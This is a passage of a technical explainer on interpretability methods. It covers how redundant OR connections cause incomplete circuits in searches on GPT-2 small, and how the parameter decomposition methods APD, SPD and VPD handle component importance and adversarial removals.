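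OR groups explain why many searches, which mostly use noising, return incomplete circuits. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR group to reproduce the model's output, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit favors dropping the others. In a group of two, a greedy search drops the first connection it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because removing both would change the output. The order of testing therefore determines which connection is kept. A gradient estimate on the clean run assigns zero to both connections, so it misses both.

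The researchers tested their method on GPT-2 small, using greedy removal, EAP and learned masks as search methods. To check the classification, they removed one or two connections that feed the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

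On IOI and two other tasks, they then found that removing the whole combined circuit from the model harmed performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuit contained more of what the model relied on. The difference was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. In the IOI circuit, OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections tended to join heads with different functions.

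The method takes about twice as much computation as a one-directional search. Its labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some additive connections appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of connections, a practical rule that doesn't guarantee correct labels. They also found no significant gain in faithfulness, which is unsurprising because an extra OR connection is useful only when another one fails. They acknowledge that this result makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits.

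Redundancy also means that two different circuits need not be competing explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search can return circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable.

### From gradient scores to random removal

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and researchers remove these components instead of heads or neurons. The split is chosen so that each input needs as few components as possible. The method has to learn the components and identify which ones each input uses.

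*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD scored every component by gradient attribution, kept the k highest-scoring ones and trained them to reproduce the model's output.

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, giving three reasons: each APD component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on choosing the right k, and gradient attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance.

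Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into simple rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A small trained network predicts each subcomponent's importance g, between 0 and 1, for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from none to full. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random removals and penalises large values of g. A subcomponent can therefore get a low g only if it can be removed in combination with all the others that have a low g without changing the output.

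Suppose either of two subcomponents can produce the full output alone, and the output is min(1, m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are their strengths. When both are at full strength, a small change in either leaves the output the same, so both get a gradient score of zero. If SPD also gave both an importance g of 0, their random strengths would add up to less than 1 half the time and the output would fall, so training would penalize this. But SPD may not show that both matter, because importances of 1 and 0 preserve the output as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. The penalty on importances, the sum of gᵖ, favours the equal split if p is above 1 and the one-sided split if p is below 1. A subcomponent that could produce the output alone can therefore still get a low importance.

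SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, and made fewer errors than APD on the models both methods were tested on. APD had split a layer in one of these models into 100 components, which the researchers now think was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to small transformers, where importance has to depend on context. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager", but an importance predictor that sees only one token at a time could score both the same.

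Random removals become less informative as redundancy grows. Suppose ten interchangeable subcomponents all have g = 0 and any total strength of 1 is enough. Random strengths would add up to less than 1 only once in 10! (about 3.6 million) draws, so training would almost never include a removal that causes a failure. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. Their method, VPD, finds these by gradient ascent on the error, so saturation can still interfere. In this example, a search that starts where the output is flat cannot move because the gradient is zero.

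Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 subcomponents in use, an average of 205 mattered at each token. Random removals raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original had reached after about 27% of its training. Removals chosen by a search did much more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents were still essential. The researchers do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, but they describe theirs as not at all robust to 160 steps.
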